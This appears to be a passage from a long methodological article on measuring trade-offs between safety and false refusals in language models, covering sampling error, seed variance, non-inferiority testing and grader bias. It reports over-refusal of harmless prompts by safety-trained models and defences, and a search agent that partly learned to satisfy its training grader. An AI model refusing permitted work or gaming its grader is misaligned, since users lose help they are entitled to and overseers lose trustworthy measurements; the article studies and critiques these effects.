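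No choice of reference point is perfect. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) recommends one that every point on the true frontier beats, so that every good model counts. But a distant reference point can make important differences look tiny, so *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) recommends a close one. With a reference point of (0, 0), cutting a model's harmful compliance from 2% to 0.2% would increase the area the model covers by less than 2%, although the cut would prevent nine out of ten harmful answers.

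*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common compromise, which is to put the reference point slightly beyond the worst scores among the best solutions from all the methods combined. The reference point then depends on which methods are compared, so adding a third method could change the ranking of the other two.

Running more settings can also increase a method's hypervolume. The old method's four operating points in the table of methods A, B and C cover an area of 0.94 with a reference point of (0, 0). The two middle points alone cover 0.89. A team that runs many settings of its own method and few of the baseline's can therefore report a larger hypervolume for its own method even when both have the same trade-off curve.

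## Could the improvement be chance?

Suppose the invented team finds that a new method lowers harmful compliance from 10% to 7% while false refusals stay at 10%. If the team repeated the whole experiment, it would get somewhat different numbers, for four reasons:

- It might pick other test prompts.
- The model might reply differently to the same prompt.
- The grader might label some replies differently.
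- Training with another seed would produce a different model from the same data.

An improvement is convincing only if it is larger than these differences would produce by chance. Each source of chance variation has to be addressed separately, so testing on more prompts, for example, does not make up for training the model only once.

### Luck in the choice of prompts

XSTest has 250 safe prompts. If a model would refuse 10% of all prompts of this kind, the rate measured on 250 of them has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

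√(0.10 × 0.90 / 250) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 250 prompts, the standard error is 2.7 points. By the usual 5% standard, the two rates must differ by 1.96 times as much, about 5.3 points, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A model with 14% false refusals could therefore pass as unchanged from a baseline with 10%.

Most papers test both models on the same prompts, which makes chance easier to rule out if the analysis compares the models prompt by prompt. The difference in their refusal rates depends only on the prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. Two models that each refuse 10% of prompts independently would disagree on 18% of them. A model and its fine-tuned version tend to refuse the same prompts and might disagree on only 4%, which is ten prompts out of 250.

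McNemar's test checks whether those ten disagreements split more unevenly than coin flips usually would. If nine are new refusals and one is a new answer, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02). The net change is eight prompts, or 3.2 percentage points, so pairing makes a smaller difference detectable with the same 250 prompts. Readers can do this calculation only if the paper reports the number of disagreements as well as the two overall rates.

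These formulas treat every prompt as an independent draw. That is optimistic for XSTest, which has ten types of safe prompt with 25 prompts each. A model that misreads one homonym will probably misread others, so 25 prompts of one type provide less information than 25 unrelated prompts.

### Luck in the replies and the grading

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so its replies to the same prompt should not vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how replies vary, using 876 harmful prompts and four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled the replies as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

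At temperature 1.0, the label changed between seeds for 12% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the grader. For Qwen 2.5, the grader alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed.

The effect on an overall rate is smaller than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of refusing each of 5% of harmless prompts, and always makes the same choice on each of the others. In two runs on the same 250 prompts, its choice would differ on about six, and the two false-refusal rates would typically differ by about 1 point. Averaging five replies per prompt in each run would reduce that difference to less than half a point.

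However, collecting more replies per prompt can't replace adding more prompts. In the same example, even unlimited replies per prompt would reduce the standard error of a 10% false-refusal rate only from 1.9 to about 1.8 percentage points, because there would still be only 250 prompts.

The unstable prompts are also concentrated in certain topics. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests received their most common label in fewer than 16 of the 20 attempts, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore give noisier results than one of the same size with few. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

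Two graders may also disagree about the same reply. Larsen's two graders gave the same label 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random grading errors tend to average out over many replies, but repeating the test doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as counting every cautious answer as a refusal.

### Luck in the training run

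The seed affects things like the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two sets of ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data and tested each copy on 440 unsafe requests.

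In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed, with the same data and settings. The replies were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some of this 9-point range is due to random sampling, but probably not most of it. Even if every reply were an independent draw, the highest and lowest of five rates would typically be only 4 to 5 points apart. However, this range overstates the usual effect of a seed because it is the largest among 20 such comparisons.

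López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone reduced unsafe replies on three general benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. This 72-point increase is far too large to be explained by the choice of random seed.

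Some of their other results are harder to judge. They repeated three of their training recipes with a second seed and compared the two runs after each pass through the data. The largest gaps were 8.0 points for false refusals on XSTest (20 of the 250 prompts) and 2.3 points for unsafe replies. They call this a sensitivity check because two seeds are too few to estimate the variance.

| Change to the training data | Measure | Before | After | Largest gap between seeds |
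|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers replace borrowed ones | XSTest false refusals | 15.2% | 5.2% | 8.0 points |
| Harmless political prompts added | False refusals on similar prompts | 32.9% | 4.2% | 6.5 points |
| Harmless political prompts added | Refusals of matching harmful prompts | 91.9% | 87.7% | 3.1 points |

The first result exceeds the largest gap between seeds by only 2 points, but the same change also lowered false refusals from 25.2% to 4.4% with another recipe, so chance is a less likely explanation. The middle result is more than four times the largest gap. The last result, a 4.2-point drop in safety, is not much larger than that gap. Adding harmless prompts therefore almost certainly reduced false refusals, but how much it reduced safety is uncertain.

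*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three ordinary tasks, one after another. Some runs also mixed in 500 safety examples, such as refusals of harmful requests. Across three seeds, standard deviations were 0.5 to 2.5 points for harmful compliance and up to 4.7 points for false refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset.

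The differences between seeds are small compared with the main effects. For Mistral, training on the safety examples cut harmful compliance from 75.3% to 1.1% and raised false refusals from 5.9% to 67.7%. But the order of the tasks, which is often as arbitrary as the seed, mattered much more than the seed did. Without the safety examples, Llama's final harmful compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible orders. Repeating an experiment with only the seed changed can therefore miss a larger source of variation.

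A standard deviation estimated from three runs, which is also how many Plaut used, is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the true value extends from about half to six times the estimate. With five runs, it extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

A paper claiming that one training method is better than another needs evidence of how results vary across seeds, though a developer choosing between two finished models does not. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, two equally good methods trained once each will typically differ by about 4 points, even when tested on unlimited prompts. Training each method five times and comparing the averages reduces this to about 2 points.

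### Why "no significant loss" is not "no loss"

Suppose the old model refuses 25 of 250 harmless prompts and the new one refuses 32 of another 250. The rise of 2.8 percentage points is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 8.4, so a large loss is still possible. The team could report "no significant increase in false refusals" without having ruled out that loss, and a test with fewer prompts would make this result even easier to get.

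A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no loss. Before the test, the team sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will still count as "no worse". If the margin is 2 points, the team needs evidence that the true loss is smaller, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss must be below 2 points.

Such a test needs many prompts. If both models really have 10% false refusals, the number needed for each model is

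n = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² ≈ 2,800

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model that is really 2 points worse to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an equally good model an 80% chance of passing (the test's power). With 2,800 prompts per model, the new model passes if its measured false-refusal rate is less than about 0.7 points higher than the old model's. Lowering the 5% limit to 2.5%, which is common in medical trials, requires about 3,500 prompts per model.

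| Margin | Prompts per model, separate sets | Prompts in a shared set, 4% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,240 | 280 |
| 2 points | 2,800 | 620 |
| 1 point | 11,100 | 2,500 |

XSTest is too small for any of these tests, even with pairing. The prompt counts also apply only if there is no true loss. If the new model is really 1 point worse, showing that its loss is below 2 points takes about as many prompts as are listed in the 1-point row.

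The margin for an acceptable rise has to depend on the current rate. A rise of 2 points may be acceptable when false refusals are at 10%, but if harmful compliance is at 0.5%, the same margin would allow it to grow fivefold. With harmful compliance at 1% and a margin of half a point, the team would need about 4,900 harmful prompts per model if each model is tested on a separate set. HarmBench and similar collections have a few hundred.

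A Pareto improvement allows no loss on either score, so claiming one requires a non-inferiority test on each score and an ordinary test showing that one of them improved. A test on the average of the two scores cannot replace these tests.

A team that requires both non-inferiority tests to pass can keep the 5% limit for each, since passing both is harder than passing one. But if the team waits for the results before deciding which score to call improved, it has two chances to find an improvement and should correct for that.

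Passing both tests also takes more data. If an equally good model has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the harmful and harmless prompts are separate samples, its chance of passing both is only 64%. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,800 harmless prompts per model instead of 2,800, and a similar increase in harmful prompts.

### A claim that depends on three replies

*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma et al., 2026) found that models refuse more harmless requests when the user sounds distressed. Adding a sentence such as "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety as I put this into words" raised Qwen3-8B's false refusal rate from 6.3% to 22.9%. The paper's steering method, also called EmoRSS, estimates how such sentences shift the model's activations in directions linked to refusal, then subtracts an amplified version of that shift.

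On Qwen, EmoRSS lowered false refusals to 7.3%, but harmful compliance rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. Each figure is a plain average over three sets of prompts, and the percentages imply that one set has 64 prompts and the other two have 32 each. Harmful compliance was zero in both smaller sets, so the increase was from 1 to 4 of the 64 HarmBench requests.

| Out of 128 prompts of each kind | Without EmoRSS | With EmoRSS |
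|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: harmless requests refused | 27 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B: harmful requests fulfilled | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused | 25 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests fulfilled | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 27 false refusals to 10 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 1 harmful reply to 4 could easily be. Even if those three replies were the only ones that changed, McNemar's test would give p = 0.25. Treating the two groups of replies as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the harmful-reply rate runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether EmoRSS made Qwen less safe, and a serious loss of safety remains possible.

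Miao and colleagues rightly conclude that their results "do not establish an absence of safety cost". The same applies to Llama, because a model that fulfils 0 of 128 harmful requests could still have a true fulfilment rate of up to about 2.3%.

Small counts also weaken the comparison with other methods. On Qwen, EmoRSS has a better combined score than AdaCD, the strongest competitor (4.69 against 5.99, where lower is better). But EmoRSS refused only three fewer harmless requests than AdaCD (10 against 13) and fulfilled two more harmful ones (4 against 2). These differences are too small to rank the methods.

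A model may also lose general ability. The main comparison reports MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, only for Llama, whose score rose slightly. For Qwen, it reports a summarisation test instead, on which the score barely changed. A later table shows that Qwen's MMLU score fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

### The best of many runs looks better than it is

Suppose a team tries 12 settings that all have a true false-refusal rate of 10%, and tests each on a separate set of 250 prompts. The lowest of the 12 measured rates will average about 6.9%. If the team tests that setting again on new prompts, its rate will average 10%. Testing every setting on the same prompts makes the chance errors tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this gap but does not remove it.

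Frontiers are especially vulnerable to chance, because luck on either score can put a model on one. If 12 identical models have independent chance errors on both scores, on average about three will appear unbeaten, meaning that no other model scores higher on both. Any of these that scores higher than another on safety must score lower on helpfulness, so together they will look like a trade-off curve.

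Researchers who optimise noisy physical systems have the same problem. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011) searched for laser pulses that served several conflicting goals. Their algorithm keeps the best solutions found so far, and they warn that solutions whose measured scores exceed their true ones, which the field calls "overvaluation", can survive for a long time and stall the search. A published frontier can preserve lucky results in the same way.

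One remedy from earlier work is to measure the retained solutions again. Averaging many readings also helps, but it reduces only detector noise and may not remove the effect of random errors in the laser settings. Similarly, testing a checkpoint on more prompts gives a better estimate for that checkpoint but does not show what another training run would produce.

Teams can also reduce the bias by limiting their choices. López-Ávila and colleagues saved up to 12 checkpoints per run, but mostly compared recipes after the same number of passes instead of picking each recipe's best checkpoint. Miao and colleagues report choosing the steering strength on half of their requests and testing it on the other half.

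A more formal approach, called learn-then-test, gives a guarantee about the chosen settings. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain it in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. The developer sets a limit, such as 10% false refusals, and tests the hypothesis that a candidate setting's true rate is above it. The developer approves the setting only if they can reject that hypothesis. The procedure has to control errors across all the candidates together. If 12 settings were all exactly at the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%.

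Pareto testing extends this to several scores, such as false refusals and harmful compliance, and uses two separate sets of prompts:

1. Measure every setting on the first set and keep the ones on the apparent frontier.
2. Rank them by how likely they seem to meet all the limits.
3. Test them in that order on the second set, requiring each setting to pass on every score, and stop at the first failure.

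Because the first set fixes the order and testing stops at the first failure, the chance of approving any setting that breaks a limit is at most 5% without further correction. Suppose the limits are 10% false refusals and 5% harmful compliance, and a setting has measured rates of 8% and 3.5%. It passes both tests with 1,000 prompts of each kind but fails both with 250 of each, because chance could then too easily explain the gaps between the measured rates and the limits.

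The guarantee covers settings of a finished model, such as a refusal threshold or a steering strength, on prompts like those in the test, but not a model retrained with another seed. It also establishes only that a setting meets fixed limits, so showing that it beats a baseline still requires a direct comparison.

### A stronger design, with a gap on safety

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used repeated training runs to test a method called GOAL. GOAL fine-tunes a model on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless but harmful-sounding ones. When the model learns to answer the harmful-sounding requests, GOAL removes the part of each update that lies along the directions most strongly associated with learning to refuse. It also trains the model to separate its representations of harmful and harmful-sounding requests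 more.

They trained GOAL and two competitors with the same five seeds on each of three models. One competitor was ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of data. The other, ACTOR, had been the strongest on false refusals in their main comparison. The table shows averages over the five seeds for GOAL and ACTOR, and higher is better in every column. The last two columns show the share of harmful JailbreakBench requests that the model handled safely.

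| Model | XSTest answered: ACTOR | XSTest answered: GOAL | OR-Bench hard answered: ACTOR | OR-Bench hard answered: GOAL | Handled safely: ACTOR | Handled safely: GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 92.2% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.9% | 95.0% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87.3% | 92.7% | 63.9% | 72.5% | 95.4% | 97.4% |

Chen and colleagues used a hierarchical paired bootstrap to allow for luck in both the seeds and the prompts. It draws five seeds at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, then draws prompts in the same way within each seed and recalculates the difference between GOAL and ACTOR. Ten thousand repetitions show how much that difference could vary by chance. Chen and colleagues also corrected for testing five sets of harmless prompts. GOAL answered significantly more prompts than ACTOR on four of the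 five sets for both Gemma and Llama 2 7B, and on all five for Llama 2 13B.

This is much stronger evidence than one run per method, but the bootstrap probably understates the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. As described, it resamples prompts separately for each seed, although every seed was tested on the same prompts. An unlucky selection of prompts would affect all five seeds together, so each bootstrap resample should use the same set of prompts for every seed.

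Sampling error hardly matters for Gemma's 13-point lead on XSTest. But Llama 2 7B leads by only 2.1 points, which might not hold up on new prompts. The percentages imply that the test used 225 prompts, so 2.1 points is a difference of about five.

The larger gap is on safety, where Chen and colleagues did not test the scores for significance because they were claiming only that GOAL maintains safety, not that it improves it. But non-inferiority tests are designed for that kind of claim. The omission is not very serious for the comparison with ACTOR, since GOAL had higher average scores on both safety benchmarks for all three models.

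The result is less clear when GOAL is compared with the original models. The original Llama 2 7B gave an unsafe reply to 1 of 516 harmful prompts in the second safety benchmark, while the GOAL versions averaged between 6 and 7. The GOAL versions also answered 76% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 26% for the original. That may be an excellent trade-off, but these figures do not establish a Pareto improvement. For Gemma, GOAL improved on the original model on both safety benchmarks and all five sets of harmless prompts.

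Chen and colleagues also tried GOAL on the newer Qwen3-8B, again with five runs. With GOAL, the model handled 99.53% of those 516 prompts safely, compared with 99.57% for the original, while the share of XSTest prompts it answered rose from 96.0% to 98.7%. A paired non-inferiority test would have made the safety result more informative. For example, if the two models disagreed on 1% of the 516 prompts, the test could have ruled out a safety loss of more than about 0.8 points for a typical run.

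## How can the choice of test prompts and graders hide a cost?

Testing more prompts and training with more seeds make a measured rate more precise, but they do not reveal a loss of helpfulness that the test does not measure. A team can do its statistics perfectly and still wrongly report that safety improved without such a loss, because its harmless prompts were too easy or its grader counted the wrong thing.

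### Harmless prompts that models rarely refuse

Lowering a refusal threshold adds few false refusals when the harmless prompts all score far below it, as in the earlier example with easy prompts. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in real defences for diffusion language models, which start from a reply made of blanks and fill in many words at once. Two of the defences they tested change only the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to be safe, and RPO adds a learned defensive suffix. Their own method, ReFuse, scores each request from the model's internal state before the model writes anything, and blocks requests that score above a threshold.

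The table shows results for one model, LLaDA-8B. Harmful compliance is an average over nine sets of harmful requests, most of them adversarial. The ordinary questions cover science, mathematics and programming.

| Defence | Harmful compliance | Ordinary questions refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| RPO | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% |
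| ReFuse | 3.31% | 0.74% | 15.56% |

RPO refused one of 540 ordinary questions and Self-Reminder refused five, so both defences seem to cause almost no unnecessary refusals. On the 180 XSTest prompts, however, RPO raised the refusal rate by 16.11 percentage points over the undefended model, and Self-Reminder raised it by 8.34. The abstract says that ReFuse keeps refusals below 1% on standard benchmarks, but RPO does even better by that measure. The paper's XSTest results are much better evidence for ReFuse, which refused only six more prompts than the undefended model, an increase of 3.33 percentage points.

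*When LLM Defenses Backfire* found a similar contrast among 11 defences. One of them, Self-Exam, has the model check its own answer. With Qwen2-7B, it raised the rate of full refusals from 1.6% to 3.2% on ordinary Open Assistant prompts, but from 8.0% to 21.6% on XSTest's safe prompts.

Testing only on alarming-sounding prompts can also miss refusals of ordinary ones. The same study included a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Across six models, the filter led to full refusals of 43% to 45% of the Open Assistant prompts but only 12% to 20% of XSTest's safe prompts. XSTest's short, tidy questions probably have lower perplexity than real users' messages.

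The paper nevertheless calls such filters "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because this one barely affected benchmark accuracy or running costs. That advice is hard to defend, because the filter blocked over 40% of ordinary requests and reduced acceptance of unsafe requests by at most 3.5 points on any of the six models.

The topics of the prompts matter too. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A test made mostly of questions about crime would therefore miss many false refusals. Models also ranked quite differently on XSTest than on the researchers' newly generated prompts, with a rank correlation of −0.16, so a good result on one difficult test does not guarantee a good result on another.

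*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed 81 models' responses to the harmful prompts in HarmBench and found that no single underlying ability could explain them. A model's average score can therefore rise while it gets worse at refusing one kind of request.

### Counting refusals instead of harm

Refusals are easy to detect, so researchers sometimes measure safety by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. This can be very misleading if every other reply is treated as harmful. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested models alone and inside agent harnesses, software that gives a model instructions and tools for scientific work. They sent each system 50 harmful chemistry requests three times. A keyword search counted explicit refusals, and three AI judges assessed whether the replies were harmful.

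| System | Explicit refusals | Everything except refusals | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0% | 54.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna in the DrugAgent harness | 8.7% | 91.3% | 1.3% |

The harness made the model refuse much less often, with no measurable increase in harm on these requests. The judges' count of harmful replies fell from four in 150 to two, a change too small to be meaningful. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would instead make the harness appear to increase harm sharply.

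The refusal rate is still worth reporting. Lee and colleagues point out that a reply can be harmless because it is incomplete or technically wrong, and that such errors are unlikely to protect anyone for long as models improve.

Counting every non-refusal as harm can also produce a false improvement. Suppose a model refuses 46 of 100 harmful requests, fulfils 3 and gives vague or safe replies to the other 51. After more training, it refuses 90 and still fulfils 3, while false refusals rise from 6% to 8%. On a graph that counts non-refusals as harm, harm falls from 54% to 10% while false refusals rise by only 2 points. But the model fulfils 3% of harmful requests both before and after, so the training has made it less helpful and no safer.

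The rule for combining repeated replies can reverse a result. On one set of reworded requests, adding a harness called STELLA to GPT-5.6-Luna reduced the average rate of harmful replies from 26.7% to 22.7%, but raised the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply in three attempts from 36% to 40%. Both differences are small, but a team that chose the rule after seeing the results could report whichever direction it preferred.

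### Replies between refusal and compliance

False refusals are hard to count when a reply declines part of a request and helps with the rest. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, had this problem with search agents, models that look up documents before they answer. They trained one agent, based on Qwen 2.5 7B, only to answer general questions correctly, and another, SafeSearch, to also give safe, helpful replies to harmful requests.

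SafeSearch matched or slightly exceeded the first agent's accuracy on three sets of general questions, but those questions did not reveal its higher refusal rate. On 300 prompts from OR-Bench, SafeSearch refused 12.1%, compared with 1.0% for the first agent.

Some of those refusals are debatable. One prompt asked for harmless compounds that would imitate a dangerous reaction in a video. SafeSearch declined to help imitate dangerous reactions but offered safe alternatives. The grader, following OR-Bench's instructions, labelled this a refusal, while Zhan and colleagues consider it arguably informative and helpful. Both views are reasonable, because the reply offered something useful but declined a harmless request.

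Zhan and colleagues also graded the helpfulness of safe replies to these prompts from 1 to 4. SafeSearch averaged 3.49 and the first agent 3.62, so SafeSearch looks only slightly less helpful by this measure, but the grades came from the same model that had rewarded it during training.

### A grader that also supplied the rewards

A model trained on a grader's scores can learn to raise those scores without becoming equally safe or helpful by other standards. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B as the grader in both training and the main tests, then repeated the safety tests with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's labels matched human safety labels on 94.3% of 192 replies, compared with 89.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows the share of replies that each grader labeled harmful.

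| Harmful requests | Training grader: first agent | Training grader: SafeSearch | Claude: first agent | Claude: SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | 32.4% | 2.2% | 34.5% | 7.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 0.2% | 40.6% | 5.9% |
| WildTeaming | 87.3% | 1.9% | 91.5% | 15.7% |

Most of the safety gain is real, since SafeSearch also gave far fewer harmful replies when Claude graded them, but the reduction was 79% to 85% rather than the "over 90%" in the abstract. Claude is a somewhat stricter grader in general, and raised the first agent's harmful-reply rates by 2 to 4 points. It raised SafeSearch's by 5 to 14 points, which suggests that SafeSearch had partly learned to satisfy the training grader.

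The apparent gain in helpfulness disappeared when the grader changed. GPT-OSS-20B rated SafeSearch's safe replies as more helpful than the first agent's on the first two sets of requests, but Claude rated them slightly less helpful on the first set (2.27 versus 2.38) and equally helpful on the second.

Graders that had no part in training can also disagree, because each has its own threshold for labelling a reply unsafe. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a safety prompt for clinical language models. On the same 1,200 pairs, the prompt reduced unsafe replies by 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano was the grader and by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 was. Across all replies that both graded, GPT-5.4-nano alone labelled 1,147 unsafe, and Claude alone labelled only 15 unsafe. A developer weighing the safety benefit against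 a loss of helpfulness could reach opposite decisions depending on the grader.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing only the wording of a grader's instructions could move the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 points. Grading seems to be less reliable for harmful compliance than for false refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two graders' results were almost perfectly correlated on false refusals (r = 0.990) but much less so on harmful compliance (r = 0.356).

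A change in writing style can look like a safety gain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked AI graders against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average in adversarial tests. It warns that some response styles lead graders to miss harmful content. Suppose a model fulfils 20% of harmful requests before and after training, but training leads it to add polite warnings to its answers. If the grader detects 90% of the harmful replies before training and 60% after, the measured rate falls from 18% to 12% even though the true rate is still 20%.

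### Scores with no room to move

A test cannot show much improvement when models already score close to 100% on it. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), GPT-4o and three o1 models all scored between 99% and 100% for avoiding unsafe output on the standard test. On a harder test, the o1 models did substantially better than GPT-4o. OpenAI later wrote in its GPT-5 system card that the standard test no longer gave a useful signal, and introduced a more difficult replacement.

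A test on which every model scores near the maximum can hide large differences in safety, as may have happened with the Claude Opus models that refused every dual-use prompt. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of one model on different safety data. All six replied safely to 97% to 100% of the prompts in two tests, but on a third, BeaverTails, their rates of harmful replies ranged from 1.2% to 40.0%. BeaverTails used a different grader, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

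Harder tests have limitations too. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that it built the newer test around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the test's error rates, like those on OR-Bench's hard subset, do not represent average use. Choosing prompts this way can also favour a new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one only 10% of the time. Real models' failures overlap, which would shrink this false gain but not necessarily remove it.

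### Costs that appear in another score

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training can greatly reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. Harmful replies fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. A graph of harmful compliance against false refusals would not show this loss.

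Training on refusals with longer reasoning reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of replies to harmful requests were still harmful. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

Later work suggests that much of the loss comes from the kind of training text used. Xie and colleagues had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the same short refusals in its own words before training on them.

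| s1.1-7B | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful replies on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| Trained on the original refusals | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the rewritten refusals | 48.7% | 1.9% |

Rewriting the refusals avoided about three quarters of the loss, but accuracy was still 9 points below that of the original model. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains models on their own output, and reports reasoning scores 3.04 points higher than with an earlier method, ThinkSafe. An improvement over another method does not show that the loss relative to the original model is gone.

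Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

T = max(0, R₀ − R₁)

where R₀ is the reasoning score before safety training and R₁ is the score after it. Their method trains on safety and reasoning together. When an update for safety would reduce the reasoning score, the method removes the part that conflicts. They report improved safety without a loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

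Under this definition, the tax can be zero even when safety training weakens reasoning. If the extra reasoning examples add 3 points and the safety examples take away 3, T is zero, but training on the reasoning examples alone would have produced a model that reasons better. Sun and colleagues use this reasoning-only comparison when they derive the effect of a single training step. T also covers only the reasoning tasks in the test.

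The choice of tasks can hide a large loss. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, a defence called Self-Defend left Llama's accuracy on school mathematics unchanged at 81% but reduced its accuracy on health questions from 53% to 14%. Some of that drop may come from refusals, which would count as wrong answers.

### Checks that expose these problems

- Test false refusals on ordinary requests and on at least two collections of alarming-sounding ones, and report the results by topic.
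- Sort replies to harmful requests into refusals, safe replies and harmful replies, and plot only the harmful ones as harm. For harmless requests, calculate the false-refusal rate twice, counting partial answers first as refusals and then as compliance. If the claimed improvement depends on that choice, report both results.
- Use a final grader that had no part in training the model or choosing its settings. Have people label a random sample of replies from each model separately, since a grader may miss more harm from one model than from the other. The sample should include many replies that the grader called safe, because missed harm will be among them.
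- Include harmful requests that the baseline sometimes fulfils. Use a third model to select difficult prompts, so that the test does not consist of one competitor's known failures.
- Measure accuracy in subjects close to the safety training, such as medicine and chemistry, and count refused questions separately from wrong answers. Compare the new model with the original and with a control that had the same additional training without the safety examples.

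## Which claims of genuine improvement have the best evidence?

OpenAI's safe-completions and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the best evidence of genuine improvement so far. Safe-completions train a model to give replies that fall between refusing and complying. Constitutional Classifiers are separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Both mechanisms could move the trade-off curve outward, to combinations of safety and helpfulness that the old method could not reach at any setting.

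### How a curve can move outward

The most direct way to achieve a genuine improvement is for the model to judge requests better, which raises its sensitivity (d′). Sensitivity rose in much the same way when Dong and colleagues trained models on FlipAct's correct answers. GOAL is meant to have the same effect.

Better judgement helps only if the model acts on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied harmful requests in languages with little training data. The researchers used a learned classifier to label each request and steered the model towards refusing when the label was "harmful". Some harmful requests still got through. The classifier had mislabelled most of these as harmless in Gemma's case, but with Qwen it had labelled most of them correctly and the model still did not refuse.

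Resetting the classifier's threshold would fix most of Gemma's failures but cause some more false refusals, because the harmless requests that the method newly refused were also close to the boundary. Qwen needs a stronger link between the classifier's label and the refusal, which could reduce harmful compliance with few extra false refusals if the classifier rarely mislabels harmless requests.

A model can also improve by learning new kinds of reply, even if it gets no better at judging requests. Suppose 100 people send the same technical question, 90 for legitimate reasons and 10 intending harm, and a full answer would help all of them. A general answer without dangerous details might satisfy 60 of the legitimate users and help only one of the people who intend harm. A model that could only answer fully or refuse would have to refuse 90% of requests at random to keep the harm that low,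 and would help only nine legitimate users.

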